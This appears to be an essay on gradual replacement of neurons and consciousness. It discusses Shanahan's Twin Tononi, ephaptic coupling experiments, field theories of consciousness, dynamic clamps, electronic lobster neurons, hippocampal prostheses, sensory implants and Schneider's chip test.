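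### Relays at every neuron

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) proposes a version of gradual replacement in which an outside computer takes over the neurons' work. Tiny devices enter the brain, and a group of them attaches to each neuron. They learn how the neuron responds, then switch it off but leave it in place. From then on, they digitize the neuron's incoming signals and send them to the computer, which works out the response. The devices then deliver that response to the neighboring neurons.

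When two connected neurons have both been simulated, the computer also simulates the connection between them, so the relays there are no longer needed. Shanahan adds this step to remove the physical feedback as well. At the end, an ordinary computer does everything the brain's neurons did, and the body behaves exactly as before.

Shanahan imagines that this happens to Tononi without his knowledge, and calls the result Twin Tononi. He takes IIT to imply that experience fades along the way, which would put someone in the same position as Joe. Experience might also drop suddenly, because switching off neurons could split one large complex into several small ones.

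Twin Tononi continues to defend IIT until someone shows him a scan of his silent neurons. Shanahan gives him three options: reject the evidence, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to choose the last, since the real Tononi considers his own consciousness the one thing he can't doubt. But this prediction is only about what Twin Tononi would say. If IIT is true, he isn't conscious, so there is no subject who could be right or wrong about it.

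Shanahan then supposes that a switch can restore the living neurons. Someone tortures Twin Tononi, erases the memory and switches the neurons back on. According to IIT, nobody felt any pain. Shanahan thinks no believer in IIT would agree to this for $10,000. But a refusal isn't strong evidence against the theory, because someone who is 95 percent sure of IIT would still see a one-in-twenty chance that the pain is real.

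Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is more troubling for IIT. When people say they are conscious, they haven't measured the integrated information in their brains, and its high value doesn't help cause them to say so. Twin Tononi says the same words through a corresponding chain of causes. It is hard to see why the real Tononi's claim should count as knowledge and his twin's as a mistake. Shanahan admits that functionalism has the same problem, since people don't inspect their brain's functional organization before saying they are conscious.

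He therefore wants to keep IIT's idea that the brains of conscious animals have parts and wholes that influence each other in a measurable way, which may be useful in medicine. He would drop the claim that integrated information is identical to consciousness, and he would not pass judgment on simulated brains before we have met one. In his view, we should decide how to treat such a being by interacting with it and investigating how it works.

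Interacting with Twin Tononi would probably persuade most people that he was conscious, but the relays would make him behave like the original whatever he felt. Shanahan doesn't think there is a further hidden fact about whether Twin Tononi is conscious. For someone who thinks there is, his proposal only addresses when people would *call* a simulated brain conscious, not whether it is. The thought experiment also assumes that the relays carry everything one neuron does to another. Shanahan's devices copy a neuron's electrochemical signals and its connections, so they would miss any influence that reaches other neurons by a different route.

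## Electric fields and other processes between neurons

A replacement for a neuron has to reproduce everything its neighbors respond to, which includes more than ordinary synaptic signals. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) quotes Block on two other routes. Neurotransmitters seep slowly through the fluid between cells, and many kinds of molecules pass directly between neurons through openings called gap junctions. Ions (charged atoms) can also carry an influence. In *Propagation of non-synaptic epileptiform activity across a lesion in rat hippocampal slices*, Lian, Bikson and colleagues (2001) put slices of hippocampus in a low-calcium solution, which stops synapses from working, and cut each slice in two. Seizure-like activity stayed synchronized across the cut, and they concluded that changes in the ions outside the cells, most probably potassium,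 were enough to spread it. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, may also affect neurons through ions and electric fields in the narrow spaces between cells, according to *Calcium Dynamics in Astrocyte-Neuron Communication from Intracellular to Extracellular Signaling*.

A designer could add a channel to the chip for each of these chemicals. An electric field is harder to divide among separate parts, because every active neuron contributes to it and every neuron within reach responds to the total. Some theorists hold that consciousness is the field itself.

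### How a field shifts the timing of spikes

An active neuron takes in ions at some places on its membrane and releases them at others. Current flows through the salty fluid outside to complete the circuit, so the voltage in the fluid varies slightly from place to place. The electric field is the rate at which that voltage changes with distance, and in a living brain it is usually below 5 millivolts per millimeter. If another neuron lies in the field, the voltage outside one end differs from the voltage outside the other. This changes the voltage across that neuron's membrane, which determines when it fires. Ephaptic coupling is this influence of neurons on one another through the electric field instead of through synapses.

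A field's effect on neurons is hard to isolate because neurons that share a field usually share synapses too. Anastassiou, Perin and Markram (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, isolated the field's effect in slices of rat cortex by blocking the synapses with drugs. They used up to twelve fine glass pipettes to stimulate and record inside and outside a single neuron. One pipette, 50 to 150 micrometers from the cell body, produced an oscillating field about as strong as those in living brains. A field of 3 mV/mm changed the voltage across the membrane by only about 0.16 mV. A resting neuron needs a change of about 25 mV to fire, so the field alone couldn't make it fire.

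The researchers then injected a steady current that made 25 neurons fire two to four times a second, and compared their firing with and without the field. The neurons fired no more often with the field on, but their spikes tended to come at one part of its cycle. When the field completed one cycle per second, this clustering rose from 0.046 in the weakest field to 0.145 in the strongest, on a scale from 0 (spikes spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (every spike at the same point). Even a field of 0.74 mV/mm had a statistically clear effect at that rate, but at 30 cycles per second only a field of about 5.6 mV/mm did. When the researchers recorded from four neighboring neurons at once, a slow field made all four fire closer together in time, although no synapses were working.

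Even such a small voltage can matter, because it changes when a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron takes 100 milliseconds to climb the last 10 mV to its firing threshold, or 0.1 mV per millisecond. An extra 0.5 mV from the field then makes it fire 5 milliseconds early, and an extra 0.16 mV makes it fire 1.6 milliseconds early. The random noise in such a neuron is 0.2 to 0.4 mV, so the field's effect is easy to miss in one cell. But the field shifts the voltage of all the cells together, whereas the noise is independent in each cell, so averaging over 1,000 neurons reduces 0.3 mV of noise to about 0.01 mV and leaves a 0.16 mV shift unchanged.

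This matters for gradual replacement of neurons. A single chip that didn't respond to the electric field would fire a millisecond or two off, about as much as noise would have shifted the original neuron's firing. If surgeons installed a million such chips, each would pass a test on its own, but the group would lose some of its synchrony.

### Activity that crosses a cut

Shifting the timing of spikes is a modest effect, and the field in that experiment came from a pipette, not from other neurons. Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University has evidence for a stronger effect. *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang et al., 2019) describes slow waves in slices of mouse hippocampus, similar to those of deep sleep. The waves moved at about 0.1 meters per second and kept that speed when neither synapses nor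 gap junctions were working.

In *Neural WiFi*, Durand describes how the laboratory tested whether the field was responsible. The researchers built a clamp that measured the field at one place in the tissue and generated an opposing field to hold the total field at zero. The waves stopped exactly where the clamp acted. Imposing fields of 1 to 5 mV/mm, as strong as the tissue's own, changed the speed of the waves, and electrodes producing similar fields could start a new wave.

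The researchers also cut the slice in two, which severed every synapse, axon and gap junction between the halves. According to *Neuroscientists Say They've Found an Entirely New Form of Neural Communication*, they checked that the cut was complete by moving the halves apart until they saw a clear gap under a microscope, then put them back together. The waves still crossed the cut, and Durand reports that they could cross a gap of up to 400 micrometers, beyond which the field was too weak. At 0.1 meters per second, a wave covers that distance in 4 milliseconds. Potassium would take about 40 seconds to diffuse as far through water, so it can't have carried these waves, whatever its role in the low-calcium slices of 2001.

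These results seem to conflict with those of Anastassiou and colleagues, whose neurons never fired because of a field alone. The drugs Anastassiou and colleagues used to silence the synapses may explain the difference. *New form of neural communication at a distance* (Bownds, 2019) quotes a summary that attributes the hippocampal waves to calcium spikes in the neurons' branches. These spikes depend on a receptor called NMDA, which the drugs blocked, so the neurons may have lacked the mechanism that lets a weak field set off a large response.

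*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues, 2021) describes a looser effect in slices of visual cortex that were cut in two, with the halves left touching. The researchers used tiny puffs of the neurotransmitter glutamate to make one half produce its slow waves more or less often. In 10 of 16 slices, the other half also sped up or slowed down, though it took about 17 seconds and didn't settle at exactly the same rate. Electrical signals from one half still reached the other with a thin sheet of Teflon between them, so leaking chemicals weren't carrying the signals. When the researchers turned one half upside down, so that its layers no longer lined up with its neighbor's, the signals still arrived but no longer changed the rhythm. They tried this in only three slices, but the result suggests that a replacement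 part has to match a neuron's position and orientation in the field as well as its sensitivity.

Waves too small to make neurons fire can also cross a cut. In *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction*, such waves crossed a complete cut in six hippocampal slices. They had frequencies of 5 to 50 cycles per second and again traveled at about 0.1 meters per second. The response to electric fields also depends on the kind of cell. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* describes work on rodent and human cortex in which the main excitatory neurons followed both slow and fast fields, while two classes of inhibitory neurons mostly followed fast ones.

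Shifman and Lewis (2017) wrote in a conference abstract that researchers still generally assumed ephaptic coupling was negligible outside a few well-described circuits. One such circuit is in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex* describes how the axons of basket cells form a dense brush around the start of a Purkinje cell's axon. The brush contains almost no synapses, but its electric field can rapidly inhibit the Purkinje cell. A chip that replaced a basket cell and copied only its synapses would lose that inhibition.

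Outside such circuits, the evidence comes mostly from brain slices, many of them in unusual chemical conditions. Durand mentions similar but preliminary results in living mice and calls the function of the self-propagating waves a mystery. Nobody has shown that a waking person's thoughts depend on ephaptic coupling. But someone building a replacement part can no longer leave the field out just because it is weak.

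### Gold strips and mica plates

An earlier theory of vision gave electric fields a much bigger role. Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, proposed that seeing a shape depends on a pattern of electric current that spreads through the visual cortex as it would through salt water. The pattern was supposed to share the structure of what the person saw. *From elements to perception* (Spillmann, 1999) describes how Köhler and Richard Held recorded steady voltages from the skull of a human observer in 1949, hoping to find such a pattern.

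If Köhler was right, disturbing the currents should disturb pattern vision. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley and two colleagues placed gold strips and pins in contact with the visual cortex of monkeys that had learned to tell shapes apart. Gold conducts far better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited the currents and distorted their pattern. The monkeys could still tell the shapes apart. A few years later, Roger Sperry and his colleagues trained cats to make finer distinctions. They then implanted wires of tantalum, another metal, in some of the cats, and plates of mica, an insulator that current has to flow around, in others. The cats kept most of their ability to make these distinctions.

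These experiments are strong evidence against Köhler's theory, which required the overall pattern of current to produce the perception of shapes. They are less relevant to ephaptic coupling as researchers now understand it, because a shift of a few milliseconds in the firing of nearby neurons doesn't require an undistorted pattern across the whole visual cortex. The mica would also have bent the field rather than removed it, since signals in the 2021 experiment still got past a sheet of Teflon. A defender of Köhler could also object that steady current passes poorly from salty fluid into metal, so the gold strips may have short-circuited less current than Lashley intended.

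Both experiments measured only behavior. Köhler couldn't dismiss the results for that reason, since his theory implied that the animals' behavior would change. A theorist who thinks the field determines how a shape *looks*, but has no effect on what the animal does, could accept every result. However, no experiment of this kind could test that theory.

### Consciousness as a field

The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden proposed in 2002 that consciousness is part of the brain's electromagnetic field. He starts from the fact that neurons in different places handle the color, shape and motion of a ball, yet a person sees one ball. No single neuron has all this information, but the field combines contributions from every active neuron. In McFadden's theory, the conscious part of the field is the part whose effects on neurons can influence speech and movement. The theory therefore requires ephaptic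 coupling to be real and to matter in a waking brain.

In *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) took up Gómez-Emilsson's related idea that a unified experience corresponds to a physical structure unified by its topology, meaning the features that survive bending and stretching. For example, pulling on a closed loop of string can't add or remove a knot. If a field contained closed or knotted structures, they would separate one experience from another without anyone having to choose the boundaries.

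Mitchell Porter, who once worked for the consciousness theorist Stuart Hameroff, made up an example to illustrate what this would mean for neuron replacement.

Suppose a person's consciousness is the state of a single, very complicated loop of electromagnetic flux. The loop coils around tiny tubes inside a billion neurons in the cortex, and the way it is knotted encodes what the person experiences. It also affects what the neurons do by acting on electrons in the tubes, which change how neurotransmitters reach their release sites. A replacement for one of these neurons would therefore have to copy its responses to synaptic signals and also hold the neuron's section of the loop. Porter suggests that chips with microscopic coils might be able to do this.

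Suppose engineers leave out the coils. Instead, the chips send one another extra messages that track how the loop would have been knotted, and each chip adjusts its output accordingly. Once chips have replaced every neuron, the behavior is the same but there is no loop. Porter concludes that the result is a "zombie", something that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing.

Someone replied that the surgery would reveal the problem long before then. The surgeons replace one neuron at a time while the patient is awake and describing what they feel, and they leave the neurons that control speech until last. The chip makers know only about neurons, so they copy the neurons' connections and leave out the loop. Because those connections work properly only with the loop, the patient should get steadily worse at thinking and perhaps become catatonic. If the patient remained well throughout,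 that would be some evidence that the neurons were separate parts after all.

Porter agreed that it was reasonable to expect impairment if neurons were replaced one by one with chips that lacked the relevant physics. He doubted that anyone could learn much from the operation in practice. At one neuron per second, replacing the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex would take about 500 years. A real procedure would remove larger pieces, and he thought it would very likely cause periods of impairment whichever theory was true.

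The reply is right about the chips it describes, but Porter's zombie has different ones. If the chips leave out the loop and everything it does, the patient gets worse and the surgeons can see that the copy has failed. If the chips exchange messages that track the loop, the patient talks and acts normally, and no test of behavior will reveal whether the loop is there. The engineers would have to know about the loop to build the second kind, so they couldn't make a zombie just by overlooking it.

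### Reproducing the field's effects

The same dilemma applies to the claim that an electric field makes replacement impossible. If the field affects when neurons fire, a chip that ignores it is a faulty replacement, and a proper one must sense the field and reproduce its effects. If the field doesn't affect when neurons fire, removing it can't change anything the person says, including "I still see red."

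Chalmers can easily accept the first possibility. He could treat the field as he treats glial cells, as another component with states that affect the neurons and depend on them. The chips would then need extra inputs and outputs. That answers an engineer who says the chips won't work, but McFadden thinks the experience *is* the field, so he will still ask whether the field is there.

How much of the physical field remains depends on how far the replacement has gone. Suppose surgeons replace a block of cortex the size of a sugar cube. The living neurons around it respond to the electric field, so the block must still produce the right field outside its surface. By a standard result in electromagnetism, electrodes covering the surface can do this by holding each point at the voltage it would have had in the original tissue. What happens inside the block then makes no difference to the neurons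 outside, so the chips can represent the field there as numbers without physically producing it. Early replacements therefore leave most of the original field in place. As the block grows, the physical field shrinks to the remaining living tissue, and once all the tissue has been replaced, the field is represented only as numbers.

If experience shrinks along with the field, people in the middle of the series are in Joe's position: their experiences have faded, but their reports are perfectly confident. So the fading qualia argument applies to field theories too, if the chips include the field's effects. Theories like Porter's or Gómez-Emilsson's allow another reply. Chalmers finds it arbitrary for experience to stop suddenly at some particular neuron, but a knot can't fade gradually. Cutting one stretch of the loop could change its topology all at once, which would explain why one replacement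 should matter more than the others. These theories still imply that the person would keep talking as if nothing had happened.

McFadden has an advantage over defenders of IIT because he can answer Shanahan's objection about self-knowledge. He can reply that the field helps cause people to say they are conscious, at least in ordinary brains, so their reports are partly caused by what they describe. A patient whose chips only calculate the field would make the same reports for a different reason. But if the chips worked, that would show that any process with the same effects on neurons can produce those reports. The field's causal role would then explain why people talk about their experience, and a physical field would be only one way to fill that role.

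The second possibility, a field with no effect on firing, is worse for the theory. Derek Shiller raises a similar difficulty for quantum theories of consciousness in a comment on Parra's post. He argues that if our beliefs about consciousness respond to the facts, and those facts are about quantum effects, then the effects must influence what we believe, but he sees no obvious mechanism by which they would. Parra replies that the mechanism probably won't be obvious, and suggests quantum entanglement as a candidate for explaining why experience is unified. This reply suggests where to look for a mechanism but doesn't explain how one would affect a person's beliefs. Without such a mechanism, people who believe the field is conscious would believe it for reasons unrelated to whether it is.

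None of this proves that a physical field is unnecessary. If Harnad's dynamism is right, the field could be the dynamical property that feeling requires. But the ephaptic experiments can't support that claim directly, because they show that fields change what neurons do, and a chip with the right sensors and electrodes could reproduce that change.

### Whether another material could do a neuron's job

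Parra thinks no chip could replace a real neuron, because neurons do too much. They respond to electric fields, compute in their branches, and may use quantum effects. He argues that even a chip that gave the right outputs would give them too slowly. A self-driving car that takes seconds to recognize a pedestrian isn't equivalent to one that takes milliseconds, and he thinks speed matters in the same way at every level of detail. The electromagnetic field in a brain combines information from many places almost instantly, while a computer must process the contributions one at a time. Simulating even some simple systems in enough physical detail could take longer than the age of the universe.

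Neurons are slow, however, so a chip only has to calculate the field as fast as they respond to it. By a rough estimate, about 8,000 neurons lie within 400 micrometers of each neuron in the human cortex. A chip that added up their contributions to the field 10,000 times a second would perform 80 million additions a second, which a cheap processor can do easily. Fitting the processor into a space the size of a neuron would be harder. A designer could also give each chip an electrode and let the surrounding fluid add up the voltages, as it does in a brain. The argument about speed would then be a reason to use a real electric field, but not a reason to use living cells.

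Parra gets his larger figure by assuming that a copy has to include far smaller details. He compares brain simulations with simulations of flowing water, which can ignore individual atoms but won't show what happens if the water gets extremely hot or someone fires a beam of electrons through it. Every replacement part has limits of this kind. Parra also notes that some isotopes of xenon are weaker anesthetics than others. This example shows that a chip insensitive to xenon would fail in some operating rooms, but not that it would fail in everyday situations, such as a basketball game.

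Godfrey-Smith makes a more careful argument, which he credits largely to the philosopher Rosa Cao. In a 2022 paper, Cao argued that what a part does limits what it could be made of, so the more we learn about what neurons do, the fewer alternative materials we are likely to find. Godfrey-Smith thinks the phrase "perfect functional duplicate" doesn't quite make sense. Two systems can be more or less alike in what they do, depending on how closely we look, and a change of material will always make some difference. For example, one process might take a millisecond longer, or two processes that used to happen together might be slightly out of step. These differences add up as chips replace more neurons. He concludes that there is no reason to expect experience to stay the same, and that it may change a little at first and then a lot.

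Chalmers argues that because the brain is noisy, a copy only has to do something the brain might have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that this covers a single operation but not how a neuron changes over time. Neurons are altered by their own activity and by other biological processes they are part of, including metabolism, so they don't respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way. A chip that matched a neuron at first could behave very differently from it a year later.

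Godfrey-Smith is right that small errors can add up. If every chip fires a millisecond late, a signal that passes through 50 of them arrives 50 milliseconds late. But this delay would show up in the person's reaction times, so the engineers could find and correct it. Other errors would be too small to affect behavior, but ordinary brains already vary by that much from one day to the next. Godfrey-Smith accepts that tiny functional differences may come with tiny differences in experience. To show that someone who behaves almost normally could have lost much of their experience, he needs another reason to think that the missing details matter.

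His reason is that nervous systems combine signals between particular cells with large-scale patterns of electrical activity, such as the rhythms that an electroencephalogram records from the scalp. He describes an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues in which flies saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. The flies' brain activity normally followed the large object's flicker. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, a rhythm in the fly's brain synchronized with the small object's flicker instead. Godfrey-Smith thinks this suggests that large-scale rhythms have a role in attention, even in a brain of about 200,000 neurons. He suggests that these rhythms could also explain why sights, moods and bodily feelings blend into a single experience, since all would alter the same overall pattern.

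The fly experiment shows that the rhythm goes along with attention, but not that the rhythm has to be electrical for the fly to experience anything. Block has also objected to Godfrey-Smith that if these rhythms matter so much, the constant flicker of electric lights should have obvious effects on experience, and it doesn't seem to. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

He thinks an artificial system might be conscious without being alive or made of the same materials as a brain, as long as it physically had large-scale patterns like a brain's. A program that only modeled those patterns on an ordinary computer wouldn't qualify. He and Chalmers therefore disagree about whether the patterns have to exist as physical activity or whether something else with the same causal organization would be enough, and the complexity of neurons can't settle that question.

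Porter makes much the same point in his comment on Parra's post, though he shares Parra's sympathy for theories in which the physical basis of consciousness matters. He says that the hidden processes in neurons don't challenge the computational theory of mind, because they only require a finer-grained simulation. Parra answers that if consciousness *is* a physical substance, then no simulation that leaves out the finer levels can be conscious, however detailed it is. This is consistent, but the conclusion rests entirely on his view of what consciousness is, not on the list of things neurons do. Someone who starts from Chalmers's view can accept the whole list and conclude only that a replacement chip would have to do more of what neurons do.

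Researchers may still be unable to build a better chip. Experiments can partly answer how closely a chip must copy a neuron before the neighboring cells respond normally, and researchers have begun this work by connecting electronic neurons to living ones.

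## Replacement parts in real nervous systems

Researchers have connected artificial parts to living nervous tissue at several scales, from a single kind of ion channel to the light-sensitive cells of the eye. These parts are much cruder than Chalmers's hypothetical chips, but they exist, so researchers can check what they sense, what they drive and how the neighboring cells respond.

### Computing the current of missing channels

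Ion channels are pores in a neuron's membrane, and the current through them changes the neuron's voltage. Since 1993, neuroscientists have used a technique called the dynamic clamp to supply the current that a set of channels would have passed. As Prinz, Abbott and Marder, in *The dynamic clamp comes of age*, explain, an electrode measures the neuron's voltage *V*. A computer then calculates

*I* = *g*(*V* − *E*)

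and an electrode passes that current into the cell. Here *g* is the conductance, which measures how easily current flows through the channels, and *E* is the voltage at which the flow would stop. For channels that open in response to the neurotransmitter GABA, *E* was −75 millivolts in a crab neuron. With a conductance of 50 nanosiemens, the current is 1.45 nanoamperes when the neuron is at −46 mV, but only 0.75 when it is at −60 mV. The computer therefore has to keep repeating the calculation, and typical systems do so between 2,000 and 50,000 times a second.

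In the crab experiment, researchers also sent a pulse of −0.5 nanoamperes into the neuron every three seconds. Real GABA lowered the neuron's voltage and weakened its response to the pulses, and the dynamic clamp did both too. A constant current could lower the voltage just as far, but it would not weaken the response. For example, if the membrane's own conductance is 50 nanosiemens, each pulse moves the voltage by 10 mV. Opening channels with another 50 nanosiemens halves that to 5 mV, while a constant current leaves it at 10 mV. So the clamp matches the voltage on one run and also some of the channels' counterfactual profile.

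An experiment on the sea slug *Aplysia* comes closer to a replacement, because the researchers first disabled the original part. When they made a neuron fire seven times a second, its spikes started narrow and grew wider. They then used drugs to block two kinds of potassium channel, which made the spikes wide from the start. With the drugs still in the dish, the dynamic clamp supplied the two missing currents, and the spikes again started narrow and grew wider.

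Prinz and colleagues also describe two limits of the clamp. It acts only where the electrode is, usually at the cell body, so it can only approximate channels far out on the neuron's branches. When real calcium channels open, calcium enters the cell and sets off other changes there, but the clamp supplies only the electric current.

The electrode can also change the cell it measures. Some leech neurons fire in bursts, but piercing one with a sharp electrode lets current leak through the membrane, which suppresses the bursts. Researchers restored the bursts by using the clamp to simulate a negative conductance of 6 nanosiemens, which canceled the leak. Chalmers's surgeons would have to avoid or correct such damage at every neuron they left alive.

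### An electronic neuron in a lobster's circuit

In the spiny lobster, a circuit of about 15 neurons controls the muscles that pump shredded food out of the stomach. Its AB neuron fires in bursts on its own and helps set the rhythm. Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, replaced it with an electronic circuit that interacted with two living neurons, called PD neurons. Their university, UCSD (1999), said the electronic neuron contained $7.50 worth of parts.

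The circuit solves three equations, which Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give along with a fourth that they added later:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* + *bx*² − *cx*³ − *dz* + *I*

d*y*/d*t* = *e* − *fx*² − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = μ(*S*(*x* + *h*) − *z*)

Here *x* is the voltage, *y* is a fast current, *z* is a slow one, and the other letters are constants. In the later version μ is about 0.002, so *z* changes hundreds of times more slowly than *y*. During a burst of spikes, *z* rises and pulls the voltage down until the spikes stop. Then *z* falls, and the next burst begins.

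The researchers connected the circuit to a living neuron by imitating an electrical synapse. One electrode in the neuron measures its voltage, and another injects a current proportional to the difference between that voltage and the circuit's. The circuit receives an equal and opposite current, so each influences the other.

According to the American Physical Society, the remaining living neurons fired too irregularly on their own to give the muscles a usable signal, and connecting the electronic neuron restored the circuit's natural activity. In a later experiment, Pinto and colleagues connected the four-equation version of the electronic neuron to a PD neuron that was still coupled to its living neighbors. The two neurons' bursts synchronized, but their individual spikes did not.

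A mismatch in spikes does not by itself show that the electronic neuron is a bad copy, because its equations are chaotic. A small difference between two copies of the three-equation circuit grows tenfold in about 230 units of the model's time, so even two identical circuits would soon spike at different times. Isolated lobster neurons also fire chaotically. A replacement can therefore be expected only to produce a pattern that the original might have produced, which is also the standard Chalmers sets for a copy of a noisy brain. It is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the equations, because Pinto and colleagues used an adjustable amplifier to reshape the circuit's voltage to resemble that of each living cell.

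Nothing in the three equations corresponds to a particular kind of ion channel. Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues had earlier used a more detailed model. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, they connected a digital neuron to a living network in real time. According to Pinto and colleagues, the digital neuron had three compartments and eight kinds of channel, and many aspects of the lobster's rhythm stayed accurate when it replaced any of several neurons. We therefore can't tell from the rhythm how finely a replacement copies the original's insides. Pinto and colleagues think the necessary detail depends on the function one wants to represent. That rule works for pumping food, where the function is known, but an engineer can't use it to decide how much detail to copy in order to preserve experience.

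A circuit's normal rhythm in the laboratory may also fail to show how the circuit will respond when conditions change. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, Morozova, Newstein and Marder (2022) used the dynamic clamp to make pairs of crab neurons inhibit each other, so that they took turns firing. In some pairs the active neuron determined when its turn ended, and in others the inhibited neuron did. When the researchers warmed the dish, the first kind tended to lose its rhythm, while the second kept it.

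Reyes-Sanchez, Amaducci and colleagues (2023), in *Automatized offline and online exploration to achieve a target dynamics*, automated the search for settings that make a circuit of living and model neurons produce a desired pattern. Engineers who choose a replacement's settings this way save a great deal of work, but the search selects for one pattern and may find settings that fail when the dish warms up.

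In a larger hybrid, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey, a jawless fish, to a chip that imitates the cord's own rhythm-generating circuits (*Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*). When signals passed in both directions, the rhythm was stable and persistent. The experiment shows that living and electronic circuits can work together, but it does not show that the chip could take over from the cord, because the cord could already oscillate.

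### The hippocampal prosthesis

The best-known attempt to replace part of a mammal's brain concerns the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. Signals pass from its CA3 region to its CA1 region. Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues built a model that predicts the spikes of CA1 neurons from those of CA3 neurons. For each CA1 neuron, it calculates

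*w* = *u* + *a* + ε

and predicts a spike whenever *w* reaches a threshold. The term *u* is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, including how pairs of spikes interact. The term *a* is the aftereffect of the CA1 neuron's own recent spikes, and ε is random noise.

In 2011 the group tested the model on rats that had to remember which of two levers they had just pressed. The group recorded the neurons with electrodes and used electrical pulses to deliver the pattern that the model associated with successful remembering. The pulses improved the performance of normal rats and restored much of the performance of rats in which a drug had disrupted transmission between the neurons. The result in the drugged rats comes closer to replacement, because the device made up for a function the tissue no longer performed properly.

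The human version, which Hampson and colleagues reported in 2018, helped tissue that was still working. A small group of epilepsy patients already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. Each patient saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Stimulating CA1 with the model's pattern while the patient first looked at the image improved short-term memory by 37 percent and recognition of the images in a later test by 35 percent.

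A comparison with unstimulated trials can show that stimulation helped, but showing that the *pattern* was responsible requires a control that delivers similar pulses in the wrong pattern. In 2024 the group tried fixed patterns for particular kinds of image, such as animals or buildings, and the results were more mixed. Memory changed significantly in about 22 percent of the combinations of patient and image category, and nearly a third of those changes were for the worse.

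The prosthesis assisted the patients' hippocampus rather than replacing it. CA3 and CA1 stayed in place, and the electrodes influenced living CA1 neurons, which still had to pass their signals on. We would learn little about experience even from a full replacement. After surgeons removed most of both hippocampi from Henry Molaison in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of events, but he could still see, talk and feel pain. It would be unsurprising on almost any theory if a silicon hippocampus left a patient's visual experience and pain unchanged.

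### Implants for hearing and sight

Implants for the senses replace lost cells more completely, and the people who use them can describe the results. In a normal ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn vibrations into signals for the auditory nerve. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, and a processor splits the sound into frequency bands and calculates the strength of each. Up to about 22 electrodes then stimulate the nerve at the places that correspond to those bands. Many users understand speech well in quiet surroundings but have much more trouble with music and in crowded rooms, because so few channels can't carry all the detail.

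A retinal implant called PRIMA does a similar job for people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. A camera on a pair of glasses records the scene, a small computer processes the image, and the glasses project it into the eye as infrared light. Under the retina, a chip 2 millimeters wide with 378 light-sensitive elements turns the infrared into electric current, which stimulates the cells that used to receive signals from the lost photoreceptors. In a trial reported in 2025, doctors implanted the chip in 38 people. Of the 32 tested a year later, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters on an eye chart than before the operation.

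These users report real sounds and sights, so at least some experience survives when electronics replace the cells that normally start it. Stimulating the brain itself can also produce experience. *A theory of neural emulators* cites awake surgery in which electric current in the brain caused emotions, visual images and a desire to act, and takes this as support for its conjecture that the cause of neural activity doesn't matter. The evidence supports the more modest claim that an experience can begin without its usual cause. An electrode excites neurons without replacing them, and living tissue still carries out the activity that follows, so a critic who thinks experience needs that tissue can accept all these reports.

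The table compares the devices by the four kinds of equivalence, taking each device as a substitute for the part named.

| Device and part | Same outputs on one run | Output equivalence | Same causal organization | Same physical dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic clamp for potassium channels | Close, for the shape of spikes | Only near the electrode, under the conditions tested | Partly, since voltage and current affect each other in the right way | No |
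| Electronic neuron for a lobster neuron | Similar bursts, different spikes | Not shown outside the conditions tested | Partly, at the level of whole neurons | No |
| Hippocampal prosthesis for the CA3–CA1 connection | Approximate, for a few recorded neurons | No | No | No |
| Cochlear implant for hair cells | Coarse | No | Only a rough match between pitch and place | No |
| PRIMA for photoreceptors | Coarse | No | Only a rough match between image and place | No |

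### The distance to a functional isomorph

The lobster's electronic neuron is the most like one of Chalmers's chips, because it exchanges signals in both directions with living neighbors. But it sits in a circuit that controls the pumping of food, and nobody has shown that this circuit supports experience. Most of the devices in people who can describe their experience are at the edges of the nervous system, and the others stimulate tissue that remains in place. Nobody has yet replaced a working piece of human visual cortex with a device that takes over its exchanges with the rest of the brain.

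A cubic millimeter of human cortex contains roughly 30,000 neurons, so the lobster method, with two electrodes in each cell, would require 60,000 electrodes in that space. Those electrodes would only read and control the neurons' voltages. A replacement would also need to deliver the right signals at more than a hundred million synapses, keep changing as the living neurons would have changed, and reproduce any effect of the electric field on nearby cells. *Does neural computation feel like something?* acknowledges that even neural replay, which needs no model of how neurons respond, is not currently feasible for large numbers of human neurons.

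None of this counts against Chalmers's principle, which concerns what would happen if a part did preserve the organization. But the successes of real implants aren't evidence for it either, because someone who enjoys a conversation with a cochlear implant still has an auditory cortex made of neurons.

### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a test of whether chips can support consciousness in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. Surgeons would replace a part of a person's brain that normally supports experience with a chip, then ask whether anything has changed. If the person reports that some experience has gone, the chip has failed, and engineers can try another design. If the person keeps reporting normal experience as chips replace one piece after another, Schneider takes that as evidence that the chips can support consciousness.

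David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel objected in 2021 that the people who need this test have no reason to trust its result. Suppose chips replace a brain region that normally supports the feeling of thirst. If the chips copy the neurons' outputs, they also copy what causes the person to report thirst, so the person says, "I'm still thirsty," whether or not they feel it.

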